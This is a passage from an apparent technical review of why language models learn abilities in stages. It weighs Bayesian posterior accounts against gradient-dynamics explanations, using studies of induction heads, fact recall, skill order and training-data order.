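Before a second-order transition, the action becomes flat around its minimum, so the posterior spreads out and its growing fluctuations are a sign that a change is near. Lavie and colleagues argue that no such sign precedes the first-order transition in softmax attention, which makes the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In an appendix, they say more cautiously that there need not be a smooth precursor in the copy strength.

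The cautious wording is closer to what the equations support. The theory uses the sequence length, the vocabulary, the noise and the prior to predict the jump, so the claim can only mean that nobody could extrapolate the jump from behaviour below it. Even that is not quite true of the equations, because the near-uniform minimum moves as data accumulate. The previous token's share of attention rises from 4.0 per cent without data to 4.2 per cent at 100 sequences, 4.7 at 200 and 5.7 at 276. Someone who knew which attention weight to watch could see this drift, though they would probably overlook it if they measured only the loss.

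In this argument, "before" refers to networks trained on smaller datasets rather than to earlier points in a single training run. During a run, the weights change in small steps, so the previous token's share has to pass through 11 per cent on its way to 19, even though no fully trained network would stop there. The posterior has no term for how fast the weights move, so it can't predict whether these intermediate values would last long enough for anyone to notice.

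Work on training dynamics suggests that preparation for a capability can be visible before the capability appears. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) followed a simplified two-layer softmax network as it learned to look up the label of a repeated item. The network has thousands of weights or more, but they prove that if the weights start at zero, they can vary in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, only three of these grew large. One makes each label attend to its item, one makes the repeated item attend to the matching label, and one outputs that label. In a reduced model with only those three, they always emerge in the same order. Tracking them separately would show the first one growing before the induction head was complete.

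The theory of Muşat and colleagues also separates the delay in learning from the amount of evidence. It assumes that every training step uses the entire data distribution, so the network has unlimited evidence from the start, and a Bayesian learner would adopt the induction head at once. The network still needs training time that grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context makes the wait about four times as long, whereas in the Bayesian theory of softmax copying, doubling the sequence length requires a little under three times as much data. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't directly conflict, but they show that a delay can occur within a training run even when the amount of data explains none of it.

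Even when components form in sequence, a given measure may not provide an early signal. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked a small transformer that had to choose the right label from two in its context. Its accuracy first plateaued at 50 per cent, when it was guessing between those two labels instead of all five that it knew. The usual measure of induction, the extra attention to the correct label, then rose as the loss dropped. Because that measure changes at the same time as the loss, a warning would have to come from an earlier component, such as the copy head.

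The Bayesian theory itself would also predict a warning if a network received more data gradually and stayed in the near-uniform minimum because a barrier separated it from copying. The two minima are equally deep at 276 sequences, but the network would switch only just below 300, when the near-uniform minimum disappears. As that point approaches, the minimum becomes flatter, and the network's attention should fluctuate more from step to step or between seeds. Lavie and colleagues expect the same signs before a second-order transition. A learner that lags behind the posterior in this way could give more warning of the jump than an ideal Bayesian one.

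## The order in which language models learn from natural text

For the copy task, Lavie and colleagues could reduce the possible attention patterns to two numbers. Predicting natural text requires spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic at once, and nobody can list the hypotheses a network might form about it. A Bayesian theory of natural text therefore has to derive the order of learning from an assumption about how text is produced.

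*A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) was an early attempt to explain these abilities through Bayesian inference. In this theory, a writer first picks an intention and then a message that expresses it, and most messages leave little doubt about the intention. A model that has learned the true probability of every message will continue a prompt as if it had inferred the intention behind it. This would explain why examples in a prompt help. If each of two independent examples leaves a 10 per cent chance of misreading the intention, the two together leave about 1 per cent. But Jiang assumes a large enough model and unlimited text. Like the work of Xie and colleagues that inspired it, the theory describes the end of training, so it does not predict when a model acquires each ability.

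### A small grammar and a long tail of facts

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) add the amount of data to the theory in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. Their syntax-knowledge model treats each sentence as a fact put into words. For example, the fact might be Alice's date of birth, and the grammar determines whether she "was born" or "entered the world" on that day. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters however large the corpus, while the number of facts is unlimited and a few come up far more often than the rest.

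The facts follow a Pitman-Yor process, a rule for random draws under which common items tend to stay common and new ones keep appearing. The next sentence repeats a given fact with a probability proportional to the number of earlier sentences about it minus a discount *a* between 0 and 1. It introduces a new fact with a probability proportional to a second constant plus *a* times the number of distinct facts so far.

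Suppose the discount a is 0.5, the second constant is 1, and the first ten sentences contain one fact six times, another three times and a third once. The eleventh sentence then repeats the first fact with probability 0.50, the second with 0.23 and the third with 0.05, and it introduces a new fact with probability 0.23. As the corpus grows, new facts appear less often but never stop appearing. With this discount, four times as much text contains about twice as many distinct facts. The frequency of the kth most common fact is roughly proportional to k^(−1/a), which is 1/k² here, so a larger discount gives a longer tail.

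### The predicted loss curve

Pan and colleagues calculate how much worse an ideal Bayesian learner predicts than someone who knew the grammar and all the facts from the start. Averaged over the first N sentences, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this excess loss is at most

(parameters per fact) / N^(1−a) + (parameters in the grammar) / N.

With a = 0.5, a hundred times more data shrinks the grammar term a hundredfold but the fact term only tenfold. If the grammar has 100,000 parameters and each fact has 100, the grammar term is larger up to a million sentences, after which the fact term is larger.

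Pan and colleagues' proof uses a limit, pointed out by van Erven and colleagues, on how much worse a Bayesian average can do than its best hypothesis. They construct a finite list of candidate sources with equal prior probabilities, fine enough that one candidate is always close to the true source. The total excess loss is then at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, plus N times the remaining error.

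Specifying each grammar parameter precisely enough takes a number of nats proportional to log N, so the total for the grammar hardly grows with N. For the facts, the list describes only the N^a most common ones in detail and covers the rest with a uniform guess. With a = 0.5 and a million sentences, it describes a thousand facts in detail. The rarer facts together account for roughly one sentence in a thousand, or about a thousand sentences. The nats needed for the detailed facts and for the rarer ones both grow as N^a, apart from logarithms, and dividing by N gives the first term of the formula.

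The result is only an upper limit, and comparing two upper limits doesn't prove that models learn grammar first. Under stronger assumptions, including that facts take the form of questions and answers, Pan and colleagues also derive a lower limit, which shows that the excess loss does fall as N^(−(1−a)), but this version leaves out grammar.

Pan and colleagues' theory predicts the order in which a model learns facts, but not that it learns each one abruptly, so it is incomplete as an explanation of stages. They assume that the excess loss on a fact seen t times is at most a constant divided by t + 1. After nine sightings, this upper bound has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. The loss could still drop abruptly while staying under the bound, but the derivation doesn't imply that it will.

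A separate calculation concerns model size. When memory is limited, the best allocation gives none to facts below a certain frequency, even if they occur many times in training. This calculation produces a threshold for each fact, but it involves no posterior because it assumes that all the facts and their frequencies are already known.

### Facts about invented people

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues wrote biographies of 400,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. They trained models with between 3.4 million and 253 million weights. In some training sets, a few people appeared very often and most rarely, following a power law. In another, everyone appeared equally often.

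When the frequencies followed a power law, the loss fell as a power of both the amount of data and the size of the model, and it fell faster when the frequencies were more uneven. During training, the loss first dropped for all people, regardless of how often they appeared in the data, which Pan and colleagues interpret as the model learning the grammar. It then dropped for people who appeared often before those who appeared rarely. A model with 7.2 million weights never learned facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, regardless of how many passes it made through the data.

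When frequencies were equal, the loss stayed nearly flat as model size increased, dropped sharply at a critical size, and then levelled off. This is the most abrupt change in the experiments, and the theory doesn't cover it because a Pitman-Yor process cannot produce equal frequencies.

The tests on real text are weaker. Pan and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and again found power laws. By comparing the exponents with those from the biographies, they estimated that the frequency of the kth most common fact on these pages falls as k^(−1.35) to k^(−1.5). This estimate assumes that a long tail of facts determines the loss on web text, which is the claim being tested. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, larger models could answer questions about more obscure ones, as almost any theory of learning would predict.

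### Simple predictors first

Older evidence also suggests that networks start with simple regularities. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt found that image classifiers rely first on averages and pairwise correlations, and only later on more complicated patterns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues extended this to language models in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They tested Pythia checkpoints on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs. The models became good at predicting this text early in training, then got worse.

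A Bayesian learner that compared these predictors would show the same order, as in the *Dorian Gray* example. But Refinetti and colleagues also derived their order from the equations of gradient training in a simple network, without using a posterior, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by the order alone.

The level of a plateau is more informative, as factual recall shows. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) also trained models on invented biographies. The loss fell quickly, then stayed near the level of a predictor that uses how common each answer is but no information about individual people. The models began to recall who had which attribute only later. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in models too small to store the facts. These models named the right employer's city about 7 per cent of the time, because 7 per cent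 of the answers were New York.

A Bayesian account predicts a plateau at this level if the simpler predictor is among its hypotheses. It must also explain why the models don't immediately start learning facts about the people who appear most often. The delay may occur because recall requires machinery that all the facts share. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention circuits for recall form during the plateau, and that the plateau is shorter when some people appear more often than others.

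A recall circuit shared by all stored people would explain why recall emerges sooner when a few people get many of the mentions. Suppose there are 10,000 people, the circuit takes 1,000 nats to describe, each stored person takes another 20 nats, and each later mention of a stored person saves 5 nats. If mentions are spread evenly, recall gives a net saving only after about 40,200 mentions. If half the mentions go to 100 people, storing only those 100 gives a net saving after 1,200. A gradient-based account can explain the same result, since repeating a few facts often gives the circuit a stronger and more consistent training signal.

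### The same order in different models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies the order of learning without assuming anything about how text is produced. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, learning simple skills before the combinations that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks combined such operations. One is to write the "-ing" form of a verb in capital letters, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". Because they built the combinations, they knew which simple tasks each one contained, though a model might solve a combined task some other way.

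They tested public checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, over at most the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80 per cent. The checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, many times the length of the jump in copying that Howe measured in Pythia, so the study can show the order of skills but not how suddenly each one arrived.

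The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, followed by changes of case, word endings, translation, and then many harder tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this agreement may come from tasks that no model learned, because Liu and colleagues ranked all unlearned tasks as tied for last.

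The result also depends heavily on how "learned" is defined. When they counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best accuracy, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was below 0.1. They argue that a weak model can reach half of a very poor best score without having learned anything useful. That is a fair objection to the relative measure, but the absolute measure also has a problem. An easy task will reach 80 per cent accuracy sooner than a hard one even if both start improving at the same time, so the stable order may partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

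In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order were random and there were no ties, each outcome would happen a third of the time, so combined tasks clearly tend to come after their parts. This could happen even if combining the steps required no further learning. A model that gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 72 per cent of the time, so the combined task would cross the threshold later.

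### Predicting the curve of an unseen task

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without using that task's own accuracy curve. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts it answered correctly to get a vector representing the task. They then predicted the missing curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

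For 26 combined tasks, the mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. The average error in predicted accuracy ranged from about 7 to 20 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues predicted from simple tasks alone, the R² averaged over models fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.69, but the average error more than doubled, from about 11 to 24 points. Predictions from simple tasks therefore roughly matched when accuracy on a combination rose, but not how high it rose.

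These predictions use the other tasks' curves from the same training run, including later checkpoints, and computing a task's vector requires a model that can already solve some examples of the task. They are therefore not forecasts, but they do show that tasks the model handles similarly tend to improve together.

### What follows from the Bayesian account

If facts have equal prior probability and improve prediction equally each time they are used, a Bayesian learner must acquire common facts before rare ones. The invented biographies nearly meet this condition, since everyone has the same kinds of attributes, and the models did learn about frequently mentioned people first. A Bayesian learner acquires grammar before most facts if grammar improves prediction enough in every sentence to make up for its lower prior probability.

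Bayesian inference predicts a shared order across models only if each skill's complexity penalty and its saving on the training text are similar from one model to another. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet the orders in which they learned skills had a correlation of 0.87. Either these skills are needed in similar proportions in the two mixtures, or differences in their complexity affect the order more than differences in their frequency. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill is needed in each corpus. With those counts, a Bayesian theory could make a testable prediction about which tasks should swap places when the mixture changes.

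The theory makes an even weaker prediction about combinations. Once a model has learned the parts, a combination that reuses them adds less complexity, which favours the usual order of parts first. But a learner might acquire a combination directly if the text often requires it, so the 22 exceptions don't contradict the theory either. The link between similar vectors and similar curves is also compatible with Bayesian learning, but Bayes' rule doesn't describe a network's internal vectors. The link would follow from the theory only if tasks with similar vectors shared part of their complexity penalty.

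### Frequency order without a posterior

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues has no prior or posterior, yet in it skills are still learned in jumps, the most frequent first. They assume that a network acquires each skill after a fixed number of relevant examples. For training that never repeats data, they suggest instead that the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. To account for model size, they assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights.

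If the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to k^(−b), the reducible loss falls as N^(−(b−1)/b) with data and as model size to the power −(b−1). Setting b = 1/a gives the same exponents as Pan and colleagues. With b = 2, for example, both theories predict that doubling the model size halves the reducible loss. Because the exponents match, measurements of the total loss alone cannot distinguish the two theories.

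The log-odds formula also gives a fixed number of examples when all skills have the same penalty and the same saving per use, so Bayesian inference could explain where the threshold comes from. To separate the accounts, a researcher could compare two skills with the same frequency and complexity, one of which saves twice as much per use. A Bayesian learner would acquire that skill after half as many examples as the other, while a fixed threshold would require the same number for both. An account based on the speed of gradient training might also predict that the skill that saves more is learned first, so a further test would have to vary training speed while keeping the evidence the same.

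An experiment by Michaud and colleagues suggests that networks don't always learn a skill as soon as they have enough evidence for it. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask asks whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly as a power law.

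There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100, and each example rules out about half of the remaining choices. A learner that knew the form of the task would need only about 17 examples to find the right bits, plus a few more to be confident. Each training step used 20,000 new examples, so even the rarest subtask came up about once per step. Such a learner would have mastered all 500 subtasks within a few dozen steps, but the training run lasted 200,000 steps. For Bayesian inference to explain the delay, the network's prior would have to heavily penalize rules of this kind. Otherwise, the speed of gradient training determined when the jumps happened.

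Natural text rarely shows such clean jumps. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. They suggest that several skills contribute to predicting most tokens. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute with ordinary text, because enough small jumps can add up to any gradually falling curve. Invented biographies would allow a stricter test, because researchers control how often each fact appears. They could plot the loss on a single fact against the number of times it has appeared in training, and check whether the loss falls gradually from the first appearance or stays level until a threshold.

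## Whether gradient training follows the Bayesian posterior

When a network learns far more slowly than an ideal learner would, as in the parity experiment of Michaud and colleagues, a Bayesian can attribute the delay to the network's prior. That explanation works only if gradient training ends up roughly where a random draw from the posterior would. Proofs and experiments support this link, but all under conditions that language model training does not meet. In a rival explanation that involves no posterior, plateaus and sudden drops in loss come from the way gradient training builds circuits.

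### Noisy gradient descent as sampling

Gradient descent is partly random because each batch contains only part of the data. The argument for linking gradient training to Bayesian inference is that this randomness can spread the weights out in the same way as the posterior.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) starts from Langevin dynamics, the procedure that Lavie and colleagues used to sample weights. Its noise is equally strong in every direction. After enough small steps, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−C(w)/T), where C is the total loss plus a term for the prior. The temperature T depends on the strength of the noise, and at T = 1 the distribution is the posterior. At T = 10, evidence would count only a tenth as much, so a switch between two solutions would need about ten times as many examples.

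In ordinary training, the strength of the noise is roughly the learning rate times the size of the training set, divided by the batch size. Smith and Le tested this formula on a small network that classified handwritten digits. Its test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate. These results are good evidence for the formula, but they do not show that the temperature is 1. Smith and Le acknowledge that the noise from small batches is not equally strong in every direction and changes as the weights move.

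Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how closely a constant learning rate can match the posterior around a single minimum. Take a network with one weight w, an average loss of Aw²/2, and gradient noise of variance b² per example. With learning rate η and batch size B, the weight settles into a normal distribution with variance ηb²/(2AB). The posterior after N examples has variance 1/(AN), so the two match when

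η = 2B/(b²N).

For 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and b² = 1, the right learning rate is 0.02. With several weights, a single learning rate usually cannot give every weight its posterior variance. If two independent weights have noise variances of 1 and 100, the best compromise gives the first about a fiftieth of its posterior variance and the second about twice its posterior variance. Mandt and colleagues prove that rescaling each update by the inverse of the full noise covariance would give exact posterior samples, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of weights.

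These results describe weights that have settled near a minimum, but a new stage begins when the weights move from one solution to another. Mandt and colleagues write that in the early search phase it is "hard to say anything general about the behavior of the algorithm". Even a perfect Langevin sampler could be slow to change solutions, because the typical time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. At T = 1, a barrier of 10 nats multiplies that time by about 22,000.

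### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Another approach is to compare the functions that training reaches, ignoring the path of the weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same small classification task, each from different random weights. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, then recorded how it labelled a fixed set of test examples. They counted each pattern of labels as one function and used its frequency among the runs to estimate the probability that training finds it.

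The Bayesian probability of a function is the chance that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network gets every training example right. Sampling random weights until a network fits the training data would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated this probability with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks.

The two probabilities correlated well across several architectures, datasets and training algorithms. This is impressive because the Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions from the small group with the highest probabilities. Changing the optimizer or batch size had small but measurable effects. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the way weights map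 to functions, and only secondarily from gradient descent.

However, the experiment cannot show whether gradient training switches from a simple solution to a complex one at the right time, which is the most important question for explaining stages. In a staged account, the learner switches because the complex solution fits better. But every function in the experiment fits the training data perfectly, so all of them have the same likelihood, and their posterior probabilities differ only because of the prior. The experiment also compares functions only at the end of training, in wide networks on tasks with two possible answers.

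### One pass over a large corpus

Language model training meets almost none of these conditions. The model never reaches zero error, because text is partly unpredictable. The learning rate rises during a warm-up and usually falls afterwards, so the weights have no fixed distribution to settle into. Abilities such as induction also appear early in training, the phase Mandt and colleagues decline to generalize about.

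The meaning of N is a less obvious problem. Mandt and colleagues assume that the algorithm repeatedly draws batches from a fixed training set. In a single pass, every batch is new, and the one-weight formula implies an effective dataset size of 2B/(ηb²), regardless of how much text the model has seen. With a batch size of 100, b² = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.02, the spread of the weights matches a posterior based on 10,000 examples, even after the model has processed a million. Lowering the learning rate to 0.002 raises the effective size to 100,000.

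If the same held for choices between solutions, the learning-rate schedule would determine when a network switches from one to another. This may partly explain why Wurgaft and colleagues' networks followed the predicted path more closely when the learning rate decreased. But the formula applies only near a single minimum, so we can't use it to confirm this.

### Plateaus without a posterior

A network with two weights shows how a plateau can arise from gradients alone. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct overall multiplier is 1. With inputs of variance 1, the average loss is (1 − ab)²/2. When a and b are both zero, the gradient is also zero, because changing either weight alone has no effect. This point is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because raising both weights together lowers the loss.

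Suppose both weights start at 0.01. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so at first both barely move. Their growth speeds up as they get larger, and the product p = ab then rises quickly and levels off near 1. The exact solution is

log[p/(1 − p)] = 2t − 9.2,

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. This has the same form as the Bayesian formula, log posterior odds = gN − c. The small starting weights play the part of the prior, and the speed of learning plays the part of the evidence. An S-shaped curve that fits the Bayesian formula is therefore no evidence of a posterior.

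A network that has to learn two separate multipliers, 2 and 0.5, is halfway to the first at t = 2.5 and halfway to the second at t = 8.5. Between those times it sits near another saddle point, where it has learned the strong feature but not the weak one, and its loss hardly changes. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It produces stages in a fixed order even if the network has unlimited data from the start.

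The two explanations do disagree about what changes the length of the wait. The table compares the two-weight network, trained with nearly noise-free gradients, with a Bayesian learner that weighs a multiplier of 0 against the correct one at a fixed complexity penalty. The figures are the number of examples needed to get halfway, relative to the original case:

| Change | Bayesian learner | Two-weight network |
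|---|---|---|
| Correct multiplier is 2 instead of 1 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Learning rate doubles | 1 | 0.5 |
| Batch size doubles | 1 | 2 |
| Starting weights are ten times smaller | 1 | 1.5 |

Doubling the multiplier quadruples the loss gap, and so the evidence in each example, but only doubles the speed at which the weights grow. Doubling the batch size leaves the number of steps unchanged, so the network uses twice as many examples. The last row is the least reliable test because some Bayesian accounts, including Mingard and colleagues', derive the prior from the distribution of starting weights, so they would also predict a change.

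### Four predictors and their circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) make the most detailed case for the rival account in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on the kind of task in which Park and colleagues had found four predictors. Each sequence comes from one of D Markov chains with ten states. The networks trained for a million steps on new sequences up to 256 states long.

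Suppose the current state is 3, which has occurred 20 times before, and state 7 followed it 11 of those times. A predictor that uses pairs of states gives state 7 a probability of (11 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.40. If state 7 makes up 30 of the 200 states so far, a predictor that uses only single states gives it (30 + 1)/(200 + 10), or about 0.15. Both are generalizing predictors. Memorizing predictors use the same counts to infer which training chain produced the sequence, then apply that chain's stored probabilities.

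To find the circuit behind each predictor, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the network's output changed:

| Predictor | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Single-state generalizing | The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence |
| Single-state memorizing | The same average, which the MLP layers combine with the current state to retrieve a stored chain |
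| Pair generalizing | An induction head, which averages over everything that followed the current state |
| Pair memorizing | A copy head and an MLP layer encode each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the last MLP layer retrieves a stored chain |

The averaged code in the pair-memorizing circuit identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues transplanted the code from one sequence into another, the network predicted with the transition probabilities of the first sequence's chain.

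Early in training, the networks behaved like the single-state generalizing predictor at almost every D. With few chains, they then moved to single-state memorizing and gradually to pair memorizing. With more than about 94 chains, they jumped to pair generalizing at a time that did not depend on D. Some of these networks later drifted into memorization, which is the transience seen in other tasks.

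During training, the loss flattened close to the values that Gibson and colleagues had calculated for these predictors. This match supports the list of predictors, but it doesn't show what moves the network from one to the next, because a Bayesian account also predicts plateaus at those levels. The circuits do add to Singh's evidence that competing strategies share parts, since both pair circuits begin with a copy head. The strategy theory of Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't include this sharing.

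### Leaving the first plateau

To explain the jump to pair generalizing, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to eight weights and a set of position preferences. Two numbers dominate its training: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer looks for matches with the current state. An induction head needs both. A rough calculation suggests that neither helps unless the other is already present, which would make the plateau a saddle point like the one in the two-weight network.

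A more careful calculation shows a slight slope in each direction. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little even without matching. These weak biases increase both numbers, slowly at first. Once they are large enough, the exponential in the attention formula makes the loss fall steeply.

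Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the short-range bias, which they did by redrawing the second-to-last state in each sequence. Attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that the wait grows as L/log L for sequences of a fixed length L, so it should be about 1.8 times as long for 512 states as for 256. Experiments with plain gradient descent matched this prediction.

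The agreement does not extend to the methods most language models use. When the network predicted every state in the sequence and trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, the wait hardly depended on sequence length. With rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, the wait did not scale as predicted. The wait Muşat and colleagues derived for their task scales differently again, with the square of the context length. Gradient-based theories can explain why a plateau ends in a particular network, but they do not yet give a general formula for when it ends.

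### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary at 94 chains as a race between two circuits. They treat the network's output as a blend of the circuits' predictions, with a share θ for circuit A and 1 − θ for circuit B. The strategy theory treats such a share as a posterior probability, but here gradient descent adjusts it, raising the share of whichever circuit currently predicts better. The share also scales how fast each circuit learns. If θ reaches 0.9, circuit B receives a tenth of the gradient it would get on its own. An early lead can therefore settle the outcome, even if the trailing circuit would eventually have predicted better. With more chains, memorizing takes longer but the induction head forms at about the same time, so above some D the induction head wins.

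Near the boundary, at 94 chains, the result depended on the random seed. Of 64 networks with different seeds, some formed an induction head early and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. This is some evidence against a theory in which the prior and the data fix a smooth blend. But it doesn't rule out posterior sampling, because random draws from a posterior that gave both outcomes equal probability would also fall into two groups.

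Gibson and colleagues then tried to change which solution the network learned. In one experiment, they cut the gradient on attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size, which slows the induction head, and trained for ten times as many steps to compensate. The boundary roughly doubled. In another, they told the network which chain each sequence came from, which speeds up memorizing, and the boundary rose about tenfold.

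Giving the network the identity of the chain had the larger effect, but it is weaker evidence against a Bayesian explanation because it makes the problem easier, and a Bayesian learner would also memorize more readily. Slowing the gradient is stronger evidence because it changes neither the data nor what any setting of the weights predicts, so the posterior stays the same. The extra training cannot explain the shift either. A network counted as generalizing if it formed an induction head at any point in the run, so longer training could only have lowered the boundary.

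This is the clearest evidence so far that the prior and the data do not fix the path of training by themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could still describe the altered runs if someone refitted its parameters, but those parameters would then partly measure the speed of learning. The experiment does not make the loss irrelevant. For ideal predictors, single-state memorizing gets worse as the number of chains grows and eventually falls behind pair generalizing, so a Bayesian learner could also have a boundary between the two strategies. The race shows that training can shift such a boundary.

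### Does memorization always win in the end?

The two accounts also differ about very long training. According to the strategy theory, a network eventually memorizes if memorizing gives any advantage in loss. But Gibson and colleagues infer a second boundary, at roughly 7,000 chains, above which their network never memorizes.

They estimated this boundary in two ways, both by extrapolation. First, they measured how long networks kept generalizing before their training loss fell below that of the pair generalizing predictor, which requires some memorization. For networks trained on D chains, this time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − D)², which diverges at 7,000 chains. Leaving aside an offset in the fit, a network trained on 4,000 chains would take four times as long as one trained on 1,000, and a network trained on 6,500 would take 144 times as long. Second, they measured the share of chains that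 a network memorized. Above about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and extending the downward trend in that share gives zero at about 5,000.

The proposed cause is limited storage. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves stored chains lowered the limit about tenfold, while changing the depth of the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference. This is a good test of what limits the simplified model, but it is still an inference that the full transformer has a limit for the same reason.

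A storage limit is compatible with Bayesian inference over weights. Gibson and colleagues point out that, for an ideal learner with unlimited memory, pair memorizing has a lower loss than pair generalizing at every finite D. But if no setting of a network's weights can store 10,000 chains, the posterior over those weights cannot favour a setting that does. The limit would instead contradict the strategy theory's assumption that the complete memorizing predictor is always available. Partial memorization is also hard to reconcile with that theory, because a blend of two complete predictors cannot store some chains and leave out others.

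The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Wurgaft and colleagues studied urns, regression and classification, not Markov chains, and Gautam Reddy co-wrote both papers. The urn experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues may even point towards a limit on memorization, since at the highest diversities the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula predicted. One network that memorized well above 7,000 chains would refute Gibson and colleagues' estimate. A network that failed to memorize would be weaker evidence, because it might only need more training. Testing a larger network would then help, because if storage is the obstacle, the larger network should memorize where more training of the smaller one made no difference.

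### Changing the order of the data

An ideal Bayesian learner that treats its examples as exchangeable reaches the same posterior whatever order they come in. The likelihood of the data is a product with one factor per example, so order does not affect it. After two red balls and a green one, the odds between two urns are the same whatever order the balls were drawn in. If gradient training follows this posterior, two models trained on the same text in different orders should end up equally good at everything, even if they acquire abilities at different times during training.

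Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, cut a corpus into fixed samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on the same samples in four orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the samples by word frequency, verb variety, or the age at which people typically learn the words. Each run covered 300 billion tokens.

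The training order affected the smaller models' final abilities. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of "wh-" question by about 9 percentage points on average. The gains were largest in models of up to 70 million weights, and there was no gain at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points on average. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order for a small model, much of the accuracy advantage disappeared.

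They also fitted a statistical model that divides training into five phases, using measurements of the weights such as their overall size. In the smallest models, all four orders produced the same sequence of phases, but the time spent in each differed. The shared sequence only weakly supports a common order of learning, because the phases summarize properties of the weights rather than particular abilities.

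Sorting also changes which kinds of text come early; the frequency order, for example, puts more computer code near the start. This makes it hard to say whether linguistic difficulty caused the differences, but neither difficulty nor text type should produce differences in a learner that ignores order, because it should reach the same result under any rearrangement. Random variation between runs is a more serious concern. Elgaar and Amiri trained extra seeds only for the two smallest models, so differences on single tests at other sizes may partly reflect the seed.

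If the differences are real, small models do not end at the posterior for exchangeable data, which does not depend on order. This would be unsurprising, because the learning rate usually falls during training, giving late text less influence on the weights than early text. A Bayesian learner could also be sensitive to order if its prior allowed the source of the text to change over time, like the prior that van Erven and colleagues used to switch predictors sooner. The effect fades by 410 million weights, which might mean that larger models are less sensitive to order, or only that they have enough capacity to recover from a bad order. Late in training, the loss of some small models trained in random order even rose, which Elgaar and Amiri link to the limited capacity of the output layer.

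Reordering the training text would be more informative if researchers tracked a single skill and counted how many times the text had required it. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains 10,000 uses of a skill, and a Bayesian learner needs to see 500 of them to adopt it. The learner adopts the skill after 50,000 tokens if the uses are spread evenly, after 5,000 if they all fall evenly within the first tenth of the corpus, and after 905,000 if they all fall evenly within the last tenth. In each case it has seen 500 uses. A network that needed many more uses when the learning rate was low would be responding to the speed of training as well as to the evidence.

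## Whether the steps in the curves are real

Researchers use both Bayesian and gradient-based theories to explain curves that stay flat and then rise steeply. Some of those rises come from the scoring rule, the plot or the choice of which run to show, so a theory that fits one of them explains the measurement rather than a change in the model.

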